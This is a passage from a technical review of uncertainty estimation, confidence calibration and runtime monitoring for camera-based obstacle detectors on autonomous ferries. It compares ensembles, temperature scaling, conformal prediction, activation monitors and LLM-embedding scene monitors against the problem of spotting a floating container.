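The closest maritime work since then uses lidar instead of cameras. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Maritime Point Cloud Detector (U-MPCD) for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, built a boat detector that estimates both kinds of uncertainty. The detector uses a multi-input multi-output design, in which one network learns to process several inputs side by side. In operation, the software copies the same scan into every input slot and compares the outputs, much as it would with an ensemble. They tested the detector on recordings made over four days along about 11.4 kilometres of the Thames in central London.

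The detector ran at 15 scans a second, and the uncertainty method also raised its accuracy by 2%. So a full maritime detector can produce these estimates fast enough for a ferry. However, its task was to find boats, and good uncertainty estimates for boats are little evidence that its estimates would be good for a container.

In a talk, Jungbauer, of the naval electronics company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, proposes monitoring epistemic uncertainty while an autonomous ship is operating and widening its safety margins when the uncertainty rises. According to the talk's summary, such measures can "robustly detect" situations missing from the training data, but the summary gives no figures. There seems to be no published test of this claim with a full camera detector and unknown obstacles at sea.

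### When every pass agrees and is wrong

The proposal assumes that epistemic uncertainty rises on new objects, which is sometimes true. Hofman and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on images of textures and on images of plants and animals from another collection. Deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at telling these images from familiar ones.

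In tests by Becktor and colleagues, high mutual information was a good reason to distrust the classifier's label but not a reliable sign of a new object. On ship images, it averaged about 4.5 times higher for outliers than for familiar images, but 7.3 times higher for images the classifier got wrong than for those it got right. A misread buoy or boat therefore probably scored higher on average than an outlier such as a house number. With logit normalisation on everyday photographs, outliers scored only 0.38 times as high as familiar images.

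The uncertainty estimates of full detectors also respond weakly to unfamiliar conditions. When Müller and colleagues tested three detectors on images ranging from bad weather to cartoons and tattoos, accuracy fell sharply but predictive entropy rose only slightly. Mielke used software to brighten everyday photographs until the detector found 3.4 objects per image instead of 4.9, yet the ensemble's uncertainty measures rose by only 7% to 10%. As Mielke added heavy artificial noise, the epistemic uncertainty of box positions first rose and then fell. Mielke suspects that only large, easy objects still had boxes by then, so the average left out the objects that were hardest to detect. Average uncertainty on a ferry could likewise look reassuringly low while the detector misses objects.

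*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects in principle to these methods because they measure uncertainty about which class an object belongs to, not about whether it is new. As developers add images of boats and buoys, fewer networks fit the training data, and epistemic uncertainty falls. The networks' predictions of which known class the container belongs to then agree more closely, even though the container is still missing from the training data.

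Larger networks may be worse at signalling uncertainty. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) averages the answers within groups of networks, then compares the groups. Larger groups disagree less because averaging cancels out differences between individual networks. The paper finds a similar pattern in wide neural networks, which may behave like large groups of smaller ones. If so, replacing a ferry's detector with a bigger one could improve its accuracy but weaken its warnings.

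*Position* (2026) notes that mutual information cannot exceed log₂ M bits for an ensemble of M networks, or 2.3 bits for five. Once all five networks name different classes, a stranger object cannot score higher. The paper concludes that these signals cannot reliably separate familiar inputs from new ones. That conclusion seems too strong in practice, given the results of Hofman and colleagues, but it is a good reason not to use disagreement as the only monitor.

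For a ferry, low uncertainty estimates are a bigger problem than high ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble gives narrow uncertainty estimates when its members' answers are highly correlated, even if those answers are wrong. Networks trained on the same seven classes could easily share a mistake, such as treating any long straight edge as a sign of a commercial vessel.

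Suppose five networks assign a container probabilities of 97%, 99%, 98%, 99% and 97% for "vessel", with the rest going to "buoy". The mutual information is 0.003 bits. For a distant boat, the networks assign "vessel" probabilities of 80%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 70%, and the mutual information is 0.09 bits, almost 30 times higher. Any threshold low enough to flag the container would also flag the boat.

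More dropout passes would not help, because they would mostly repeat the same mistake. GroupEnsemble's five sets of queries share nearly all of their network, so they may be especially likely to make the same mistake. Training an ensemble's members on different images or with different designs might help, though they would still have no examples of containers. A distance score is more likely to flag the container, because the container's features may be far from those of every known vessel even when all five networks classify it as a vessel.

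## Whether confidence stays reliable when conditions change

A planner usually receives one confidence per detection, and it can act sensibly on a confidence of 0.9 only if about nine in ten such detections are right. Agreement of this kind is calibration. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show how a vehicle could use it. Suppose that a missed object costs λ times as much as a false alarm, and that a box has a probability p of being a real object. Discarding the box costs λp on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the software should keep the box if

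p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

A ferry operator who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with a confidence of at least 0.1. But if fog changes how often such boxes are right, that cutoff no longer gives the balance the operator chose.

### Measuring the gap

A detection usually counts as correct only if its class is right and its box has an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the annotator's box. This threshold is strict for small, flat objects. If a distant kayak is 40 pixels wide and 7 high, a box of the correct size placed 3 pixels too high has an intersection over union of only 0.4 and counts as wrong, even though a ferry could use it to avoid the kayak.

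To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the detections into M groups by confidence, often in steps of 0.1, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is right:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of detections in group m, N is the total, acc_m is the share that is right and conf_m is the average confidence. The detection version, D-ECE, replaces acc_m with precision:

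D-ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |precision_m − conf_m|

Suppose a ferry's detector reports 1,000 objects in clear weather, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 900 are right. The D-ECE is 0. In fog it again reports 1,000 objects at 0.9, but only 700 are right, so the D-ECE is 0.2. The planner receives 0.9 both times, so it can't tell from the confidence alone that the detector is less accurate in fog.

A single figure for a whole test set can hide the gap too. If 95% of the detections come from clear weather and 5% from fog, 89% are right overall and the D-ECE is only 0.01. A single figure can also hide differences by distance. If 900 of 1,000 detections are correct, that could include all 500 detections of nearby boats but only 400 of the 500 detections of distant ones. In *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, Küppers (2023) therefore measures and corrects calibration by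 a box's position and size as well as its confidence.

D-ECE also ignores how well a correct box fits. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If that overlap is 0.8, the clear-weather detector should report a confidence of 0.72 instead of 0.9. For collision avoidance, D-ECE is probably easier to use, since the planner's decisions depend mainly on whether something is there.

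### Tests on shifted images

Much of the evidence comes from everyday photographs and road scenes. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) compared how two well-known detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, performed on real photographs from the collection used for training and from another collection containing the same classes. They used two sets of classes, one with ten traffic objects and the other with only giraffes and elephants. The table also gives mean average precision (mAP).

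| Classes and detector | mAP, original → shifted | Calibration error, original → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, DETR | 0.49 → 0.38 | 0.059 → 0.099 |
| Traffic, Faster R-CNN | 0.47 → 0.39 | 0.085 → 0.150 |
| Animals, DETR | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.053 → 0.046 |
| Animals, Faster R-CNN | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.140 → 0.112 |

This error combines the gaps for every class, including background, so the traffic and animal figures are not comparable with each other. Calibration got much worse on traffic but slightly better on animals, probably because the animals in the new photographs were about 50% larger and there were fewer per image. Calibration seems to worsen when the new images are harder, as images taken in fog or at dusk usually are. The entropy of the detectors' class probabilities looked about the same on both sets of traffic images, so it could not be used to detect the worse calibration.

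Oksuz and colleagues built a larger test, the Self-Aware Object Detection benchmark. A detector has to decide whether to accept each image, and give calibrated confidences for the images it accepts. There are two versions, one for everyday objects and one for driving. Each uses three kinds of images:

- 45,000 images of known classes, from a different collection than the training images
- copies of these at three levels of severity, with software adding fog, blur, noise or one of 12 other defects
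- 110,000 images that contain no object of a known class

For the accept-or-reject decision, the researchers averaged one minus the confidence over the three most confident detections. They also corrected the confidences with a straight line fitted on ordinary images. On everyday objects, this correction reduced Faster R-CNN's calibration error from 43% to 18%. With the whole system running, the error was 17.3% on the ordinary test images and 18.1% on the damaged copies, so the confidences stayed about as reliable. But the detector itself got worse, with a combined measure of missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes rising from 75% to 84%.

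The benchmark's overall score combines detection, calibration and the choice of images to reject. The best detectors scored 43.5% on everyday objects and 44.7% on driving, out of a possible 100%. The rejection rule would also need changing for a ferry. It might reject images of empty water, the most ordinary view at sea, because they contain no confident detections. It would accept an image of three clearly visible sailing boats even if a container were floating between them.

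Results are less consistent in real bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime road images and tested them on real images from another collection. The table shows the ECE for three of them.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
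| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

YOLOv8m's mAP was 53% lower at night than in clear weather, and it found only 7 of 57 buses. Even so, it appears almost perfectly calibrated in all conditions, and slightly better calibrated at night.

The number of low-confidence boxes in the calculation may be part of the explanation. In the foggy example, suppose the detector also outputs 9,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, and 90 of them are right. Those boxes are perfectly calibrated, so they reduce the D-ECE from 0.2 to 0.02 without making the confident detections more reliable. Oksuz and colleagues demonstrated this effect by adding dummy boxes with zero confidence, which lowered the calibration error but left average precision unchanged. A calibration error reported for a ferry should therefore cover only boxes above the confidence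 cutoff that its planner uses.

### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the best-known way to correct a trained network's confidence. Developers divide all the raw scores f_k by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(f_k / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the shares more even, which lowers the confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose T using labelled images that the network did not train on, usually by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the share given to the correct class. This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the detector still gives each object the same name.

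In the ferry example, the clear-weather detections need no correction, so T is 1. For a detector that scores each class separately, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. Lowering that confidence to 0.7, which would be right in fog, requires a T of about 2.6. But the same temperature would also lower 0.9 to 0.7 in clear weather, where 90% of the detections are right. No single temperature works for both conditions, and the formula doesn't account for the weather.

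In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues measured how much the choice of images matters when fitting isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits a rising curve to the relationship between confidence and correctness. Without correction, their detector had a D-ECE of 12.8% on everyday photographs. Fitting the curve on matching photographs reduced this to 1.3%, but fitting it on a different collection raised it to 14.2%.

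They also fitted curves on ordinary images and tested them under new conditions. The next table compares confidence with the average overlap between predicted and real boxes, in percentage points.

| Test images | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| City streets, clear | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| City streets with synthetic fog | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Everyday photographs | 12.7 | 7.7 |
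| Everyday photographs from another collection | 16.4 | 17.2 |

The clear-weather correction still worked well in synthetic fog, so corrections don't always fail when conditions change. However, synthetic fog leaves the streets, camera and objects the same. The correction made the error slightly worse on a new collection of images, where all three were different. For a ferry, moving to another harbour is probably more like the new collection, and real fog may fall in between.

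Studies in other fields also found limits to temperature scaling. On satellite images with simulated cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that it reduced calibration error when the cloud was light but was increasing it by the time the cloud reached the fourth of five severity levels. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested detectors of small drones and found that a temperature of 0.63 slightly worsened the ECE of an already well-calibrated detector, from 0.051 to 0.058. The scaling also changed which detections passed the fixed cutoffs, which made tracking worse. A developer who corrects a ferry's confidences therefore has to set the planner's cutoff again.

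### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any trained network. For a classifier and a target of 90%, developers could proceed as follows:

1. They collect 99 labelled objects that the network did not train on.
2. For each one, they calculate one minus the share that the network gave to the correct class. A high result means that the network did badly.
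3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new object, the software lists every class for which one minus its share is no higher than the limit.

The list might be "commercial vessel or leisure craft", and the planner can then choose a route that is safe for both.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new object comes from the same source as the other 99, so that any order of the 100 is equally likely. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. The new object's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network's confidences are not calibrated, although a bad network produces longer lists.

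However, the 90% is an average. The figure could be 95% for sailing boats and 60% for kayaks, or 92% in clear weather and 50% in fog. Images from the same crossing also resemble one another, so 99 frames of one sailing boat provide far less evidence than frames of 99 different boats.

The assumption fails when a ship enters new waters. If the 99 objects come from the Limfjord and the new one comes from a harbour in Norway, the 100 are no longer interchangeable, because the new object is always the Norwegian one. If boats there are harder for the network to classify, the new object's result will tend to rank above 90, and the lists will miss the right class more than 10% of the time. Mathematicians can limit this increase in errors if they know how different the two sources are, but Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows this in practice.

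Taylor and colleagues apply a related method, conformal risk control, to a detector's confidence cutoff. They choose the highest cutoff τ that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per image, and α is the share of misses the operator will accept. The extra term treats one further image as if the detector had missed everything in it. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% on those images.

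In tests on real road images, the limit for missed objects was 20%. With one cutoff for all weather, the software missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and with a cutoff set on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate cutoffs for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image at night. At ten images a second, even the lower figure means 430 false alarms every second. The software also has to identify the current condition, and attempts to do this from the camera alone did not reliably identify fog.

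A ferry operator could do the same with separate sets of labelled images for day, dusk and fog. For new waters, someone would first have to collect and label images there, and images from a first week in summer would not represent winter conditions.

### How little has been measured on ships

A search of maritime work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of how a ship-camera detector's calibration error changes with weather. Liu and colleagues report that blurred edges, moving water and changes in size can make confidence unreliable, which makes the lack of measurements more troubling. The closest work is still by Becktor and colleagues, who aimed for well-calibrated networks but tested only a classifier, not a full detector.

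*Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026), a study of maritime surveillance cameras, uses "calibration" to mean matching a detector's accuracy to visibility in metres. This could help an operator decide at what visibility a detector stops being useful, but it doesn't show whether detections with a confidence of 0.9 are still right 90% of the time. *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, addresses how blur, noise, bad weather and partly hidden objects affect fast detectors for unmanned vessels. This kind of robustness is separate from calibration of confidence, because a detector that loses accuracy can still be well calibrated if its confidence falls to match.

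A calibration study at sea would be fairly simple but slow, because ferries meet few boats in dense fog and hundreds of frames of one boat don't count as independent detections. Even if 70 of 100 independent detections were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Until someone collects such data, the road figures are a reason to check a ferry detector's confidence scores in each condition, but they can't be used to predict how large the gap between confidence and accuracy will be.

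### Objects without a box

A detector can be perfectly calibrated over known classes and still miss every floating container, because calibration is measured only on the objects it boxes. Suppose the clear-weather images from the earlier example also show 100 floating containers. If the detector misses them all, it still reports 1,000 objects, of which 900 are right, and the D-ECE remains 0. If it boxes ten of them and labels them as vessels with a confidence of 0.9, the D-ECE rises only to 0.009.

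Some measures do include missed objects. Huseljic and colleagues count each one as if the detector had called it background with 100% confidence. This works only for labelled objects. If a container in the test images is unlabelled, the measure treats its pixels as background, and a detector scores better by ignoring it. When tested on images of unknown classes, the researchers' detectors predicted only background, with high confidence. The researchers conclude that a car with such a detector could not tell a flock of sheep from an empty road.

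Conformal methods have the same limit. Many of them cover only objects the detector has already found. Taylor and colleagues use a version that counts misses, but only of labelled objects in known classes. It also cannot recover an object that the detector doesn't box at any cutoff. If 25% of the objects are never boxed, no cutoff can keep the misses below 20%.

A ferry's planner needs the probability that the water ahead is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors give no such probability, so there is nothing to correct. Segmentation doesn't provide it directly either. A container 33 pixels wide and 3 high covers 99 pixels. If each pixel in a patch that size has a 99% chance of being water and the software treats the pixels as independent, the calculated chance that the whole patch is water is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. For a patch ten times as large,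 it is almost zero, even on an empty sea. The predictions for neighbouring pixels actually tend to be right or wrong together, and the separate percentages don't show how strongly they are correlated.

The paper also tests a way to derive the probability of empty space from the confidences of two detectors. For test areas of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.99 without correction, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.002 with Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the raw score as well as multiplying it. But when the same correction was applied to areas of other sizes, the error was about as high as with no correction. A ferry would need this probability for areas of many sizes, because the same stretch of water covers more of the image as the ferry approaches.

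## Monitors that judge the whole image

A detector that misses a container produces no confidence score for it. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors in road vehicles, gives this as a reason confidence alone cannot reveal missed objects. A whole-image monitor scores every frame against nominal data, even when the detector finds nothing.

The comparison can use basic properties of the picture, the detector's internal values or a description of the scene. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, instead monitor the predicted motion of simulated vessels. This can reveal a strong current or a steering fault, but it can't reveal a container in the water before the vessel hits it.

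### Checking the camera's view

Some monitors only measure a few properties of the image. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of the four falls outside its usual range in the training images. If each range leaves out the most extreme 1% of ordinary images, and the four measurements vary independently, the monitor flags about 4% of ordinary images.

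On the ferry, dusk would probably trip the brightness check, but the container would barely change any of the four numbers.

A dirty or blocked lens is a more serious fault, because part of the scene is missing from the image. In *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*, Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues (2023), based mostly at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), measured how much this harms a ship detector. They used images from a lock in Bremerhaven harbour and a Faster R-CNN detector trained on seven classes of ship. In 200 images showing 672 ships, they used software to cover part of every ship with a blurred patch. They varied the patches' position, brightness and size, which gave 176 versions of each image, including the original.

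As the patches grew to cover 90% of each ship's bounding box, the average F1 score fell almost linearly from about 0.9 to 0.1. Misclassifications and false detections of ships were most common when the patches covered 50% to 60% of each box. With larger patches, the detector mostly missed the ships.

The patches also made the detector's confidence misleading. In the original images, correct detections had confidences close to 1, and misclassified ships had lower ones. When patches covered about 60% of each ship, the confidence of correct detections fell to roughly that of misclassified ships in the original images. Software that had no information about the obstruction could therefore reject correct detections.

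These percentages measure how much of the ship was covered, not how much of the lens. Every patch sat directly over a ship, whereas a smear across 60% of a ferry's lens might hide some boats completely and leave others fully visible. The cameras were also fixed in place overlooking a harbour, so the study doesn't show how spray or ice affects a camera on a moving vessel.

The study recommends adding an obstruction detector but doesn't test one. The group had compared candidates a year earlier. Costa de Oliveira, Niemi and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Camera Obstruction Detection Using Single Value Image Metrics and Data Augmentation*, found that even a statistic as simple as skewness gave good results. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution of pixel brightness is:

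skewness = (1/N) Σ_i [(x_i − μ) / σ]³

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over the image, and N is the number of pixels. Suppose a clean image has brightnesses spread symmetrically around 150, with a standard deviation of 30. Its skewness is 0. If a dark smear with a brightness of 30 covers a tenth of the image, the skewness falls to about −1.

A dark quay or a low sun can also change the skewness. A ship's software could tell the difference by checking whether the patch stays in place in the frame while the view moves. Many older methods for surveillance cameras rely on a still or known background, which makes them unsuitable for a ship.

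Some problems can be corrected automatically. *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a ground vehicle that monitors motion blur and sensor noise, then adjusts the camera's settings to keep object detection working as well as possible. This could help at dusk, when a longer exposure reduces noise but increases blur.

### Reading the detector's internal values

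A clean, well-exposed image can still be unlike anything in the detector's training data. Activation monitors look for signs of this inside the detector. A network consists of many small units called neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, developed a monitor of this kind for road vehicles:

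1. They ran 500 training images through the detector and recorded the activations of every neuron in one of its last layers.
2. For each neuron i, they calculated the average μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. The neuron's normal range is μ_i ± kσ_i, with k close to 2. If its activations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall in this range.
3. For a new image, the monitor calculates the share of neurons outside their normal ranges.
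4. It compares this share with the shares for 100 other ordinary images, called the calibration set. The p-value is the proportion of these images whose share is at least as high. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 5%.

Suppose 12% of the neurons are out of range for a new image, and only 3 of the 100 calibration images have a share that high. The p-value is 3%, so the monitor raises an alarm.

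The table shows how many images out of 100 the monitor flagged in each test when it used the detector's last hidden layer. The neighbouring layer gave similar results.

| Test images | Flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images from the training collection, Cityscapes | 3 |
| The same collection, weak random noise (variance 0.02) | 7 |
| The same collection, stronger noise (0.04) | 91 |
| The same collection, strongest noise (0.06) | 100 |
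| The same collection, scattered black and white pixels | 100 |
| The same collection, weakest deliberate attack on the detector | 65 |
| KITTI, another road collection | 100 |
| A2D2, another road collection | 100 |

The seemingly perfect results on the other road collections could be a problem in practice. KITTI was also filmed from a moving car in a German city, so its scenes are much like those in Cityscapes. The paper counts every alarm on KITTI as correct because the images came from a different source, and doesn't report how well the detector worked on them. If the detector worked well, all 100 alarms were unnecessary. On a ferry, such a monitor might raise a continuous alarm after the operator replaced a camera.

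The weak noise caused the opposite problem. The detector found far fewer objects, but the monitor flagged only 7 images, compared with 3 without noise. Hashemi and colleagues consider this less critical because the detector still found large objects. At sea, though, small objects are often the ones the crew hasn't noticed either.

The method is also poorly suited to finding a single new object. An earlier version, for classifiers, had separate normal ranges for each class. Hashemi and colleagues dropped the classes because a street image contains many objects, and a pedestrian affects only a small fraction of the neurons. A distant container would also affect few neurons, since it covers about 0.05% of the ferry's image. Even if it pushed every neuron out of range across an area ten times its size, the monitor's score would rise by only half a percentage point. None of the tests placed an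 unknown object in an otherwise familiar scene.

An alarm from an activation monitor also doesn't show what caused it. Dario and colleagues point out that the network's internal values depend on both the image and how the network interprets it, so an alarm may mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one. They argue that researchers should judge these monitors by whether they predict the detector's errors, not by whether they recognise images from another source.

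Some newer monitors learn to predict errors directly. *LFA* (2026) trains one for road vehicles by marking a frame as an error if the detector misses even one labelled object. Earlier monitors learned to predict the detector's average precision on a frame, which can hide a single miss. But if nobody has labelled a container in a training image, missing it doesn't count as an error, so the monitor can't learn from that miss.

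According to *TRIM*, early layers work better than late ones for monitoring lidar detectors because they keep more spatial detail. Early layers might also work better for small obstacles in a ferry's camera images, but Hashemi and colleagues monitored only the last two hidden layers.

The distance between internal features can also serve as a score for the whole image. In a master's thesis, Chen and Wang (2025) found that a road detector generally performed worse as this distance grew. The street scenes were simulated, and the clearest outliers were unrelated pictures of animals, which are much easier to flag than an ordinary harbour containing one strange object.

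### Comparing descriptions of the scene

A different approach is to compare what images mean rather than how they look. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or an image, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used embeddings to monitor drones and simulated cars. Christensen and colleagues adapted the method to ship cameras and describe a small test in an appendix to their paper. For each image, their monitor works like this:

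1. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, writes one sentence about the scene. Its instructions are to focus on objects and hazards that matter for navigation, and to leave out the ship itself and the people on board.
2. A second model turns the sentence into an embedding e_t.
3. The software compares e_t with the stored embeddings e_i of 1,000 nominal images, which went through the same two steps beforehand.
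4. It calculates the novelty score from the closest match:

s = 1 − max_i [ (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. If the stored sentence closest to "A sailing boat passes a marina" has a similarity of 0.88, the score is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the best match for "A shipping container floats ahead" has a similarity of 0.70, the score is 0.30.

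Christensen and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 nominal images against only the other 999, because an image always matches itself perfectly. They set the threshold at the 95% quantile, the smallest value that at least 950 of the scores did not exceed. This was 0.2375, so the monitor raises an alarm when the best similarity is below 0.7625. In the example above, it would flag the container but not the sailing boat.

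This quantile threshold needs no images of anomalies, so a ferry operator who has none can still set it. The monitor will flag about 5% of ordinary images if they resemble the stored ones, but the threshold doesn't guarantee how many anomalies it will catch. For a test with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a set of example scenes.

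The threshold also depends on how varied the stored images are. If they include neighbouring frames from the same video, almost every image has a near-duplicate. The scores and the threshold are then too low, so the monitor raises too many false alarms on later crossings.

Using only the closest match also makes the monitor sensitive to odd stored images. One nominal image of a drifting log could make it classify every later log as normal. In text-only tests by Sinha and colleagues, scores based on several close matches worked better when there were few stored examples. The variety of things in the examples also mattered more than the number of examples.

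### All ten anomalies caught

The nominal images came from ABOSHIP PLUS, a collection of maritime images. Christensen and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 other images from the same collection and on ten that they had edited to show hazards, such as a dock on fire, ice sheets and floating containers. The monitor flagged all ten anomalies and about 4% of the nominal images.

Ten anomalies are too few to estimate a detection rate well. A monitor that catches only 75% of such scenes would catch all ten about 6% of the time. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 10%. At one image a second, a 4% rate would mean over a hundred false alarms an hour. The rate could be higher on a new route, because the test images came from the same collection as the stored ones.

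The edited hazards may also have been easier to notice than real ones. A burning dock or a sheet of ice is likely to be the main subject of a one-sentence description. The appendix doesn't report how large the floating containers appeared in the images, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a container only a few pixels high.

The monitor processes one image every 1 to 2 seconds, including the time the cloud service takes to write the sentence. At 8 knots, the ferry moves 4 to 8 metres between images. This rate is fast enough to trigger the cautious manoeuvre described in the same paper, but the monitor stops working if the ferry loses its connection to the cloud.

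Sinha and colleagues ran a similar monitor on a small onboard computer at almost 19 images a second. It used a list of objects from an open-vocabulary detector instead of a sentence from a large model. This brings back the original problem, since any object the detector misses is also missing from the list.

### What the sentence leaves out

An image of the ferry's crossing might produce the sentence "Several sailing boats are moored along a pier on calm water at dusk." This accurately describes what is most visible but omits the container. The embedding model never receives the image, so it can't detect the container either. The sentence probably resembles many of the stored ones, in which case the monitor raises no alarm.

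The monitor can still miss a container when the sentence includes it. GPT-4o might call it "a small boat". In a cargo port, many nominal sentences mention containers on the quay, so a sentence about one in the water might not differ enough from them to be flagged. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar confusion in their tests for an air taxi, where a swarming flock of birds was an anomaly but could seem similar to a single flying bird, which was normal.

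In their tests on simulated road scenes, accuracy depended heavily on the description of the scene. The anomalies were a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off. With corrected lists of the objects in view, the better text monitor was 94% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 70% with the detector's own lists, which sometimes missed the anomaly or included things that weren't there. Part of the drop was probably due to the simulated images, because the detector was trained on real photographs.

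A smaller embedding model generally became less accurate as the number of objects in a scene increased, while a model about 64 times as large stayed accurate. Christensen and colleagues don't test how well their monitor works in crowded harbours. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer one would probably include more objects, but a single sentence has room for only a few.

A monitor can embed the image directly, without first describing it in a sentence. Sinha and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They first stored ordinary images from all the simulated routes, then left out every route on which an anomaly appeared. The text monitor in this table used the larger embedding model and the corrected object lists.

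| Monitor | Test routes among the stored images? | Anomalies caught | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | 95% | 5% |
| Text | No | 96% | 19% |
| Image (CLIP) | Yes | 86% | 5% |
| Image (CLIP) | No | 99% | 57% |

On unfamiliar routes, the image monitor flagged more than half of the ordinary images. CLIP's embeddings reflect appearance as well as meaning, so different buildings or road surfaces can look like anomalies. Text descriptions leave out most of these details, so they are more suitable for a ferry that changes routes. Even so, the text monitor flagged nearly four times as many ordinary images on unfamiliar routes as on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a variant that groups CLIP embeddings into clusters and flags any image that belongs to none of them, but it would presumably also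 flag many ordinary images in new surroundings.

A ferry could give small objects more weight by applying either monitor only to the water ahead. Cropping the image to a quarter of its width and a quarter of its height would increase the container's share of the picture sixteenfold, to about 0.8%. The stored images would have to be cropped the same way. With less of the harbour in view, the sentence would be more likely to mention the container, but also a wake or a patch of foam.

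## Telling weather, light and sea state from a new object

Fog and a floating container can both raise a novelty score, but a ferry should respond to them differently. The container is a hazard in one place, so the ferry can steer round it. Fog makes the camera less reliable everywhere, so the ferry should slow down and depend more on radar. The score alone doesn't show which of them raised it. If a familiar sailing boat in fog and a container in clear weather both score 0.5, any threshold that flags the container also flags the boat.

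Papers often call domain shift "covariate shift" and the appearance of new kinds of object "semantic shift". Most OOD detectors are designed to find only new kinds of object. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that, by convention, a familiar object in different light counts as in-distribution because the classifier should still be able to classify it correctly. That assumption fails in thick fog at sea, where a monitor could get a perfect score under this convention without warning that fog had made the object detector useless.

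*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the features of large pretrained models to detect both weather changes and new objects with a single approach. On a ferry, a monitor like this would give a warning in fog, but someone would still have to find out what caused it.

### The right output in each case

The software has to determine both whether the camera is reliable in this scene and whether there is an unfamiliar object in the water.

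| | Known object, such as a sailing boat | Unknown obstacle, such as a container |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | Name and position of the boat, no alarm | Object alarm with a position |
| Shifted scene | Name and position of the boat, plus a scene alarm if the detector is unreliable in these conditions | Object alarm with a position if the container is visible, plus a scene alarm if the detector is unreliable |

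If fog hides the container completely, the image looks the same as one of fog over empty water. No camera-only method can then raise an object alarm, so a scene alarm is the best possible output. The planner therefore shouldn't treat the lack of an object alarm in fog as evidence that the water is clear.

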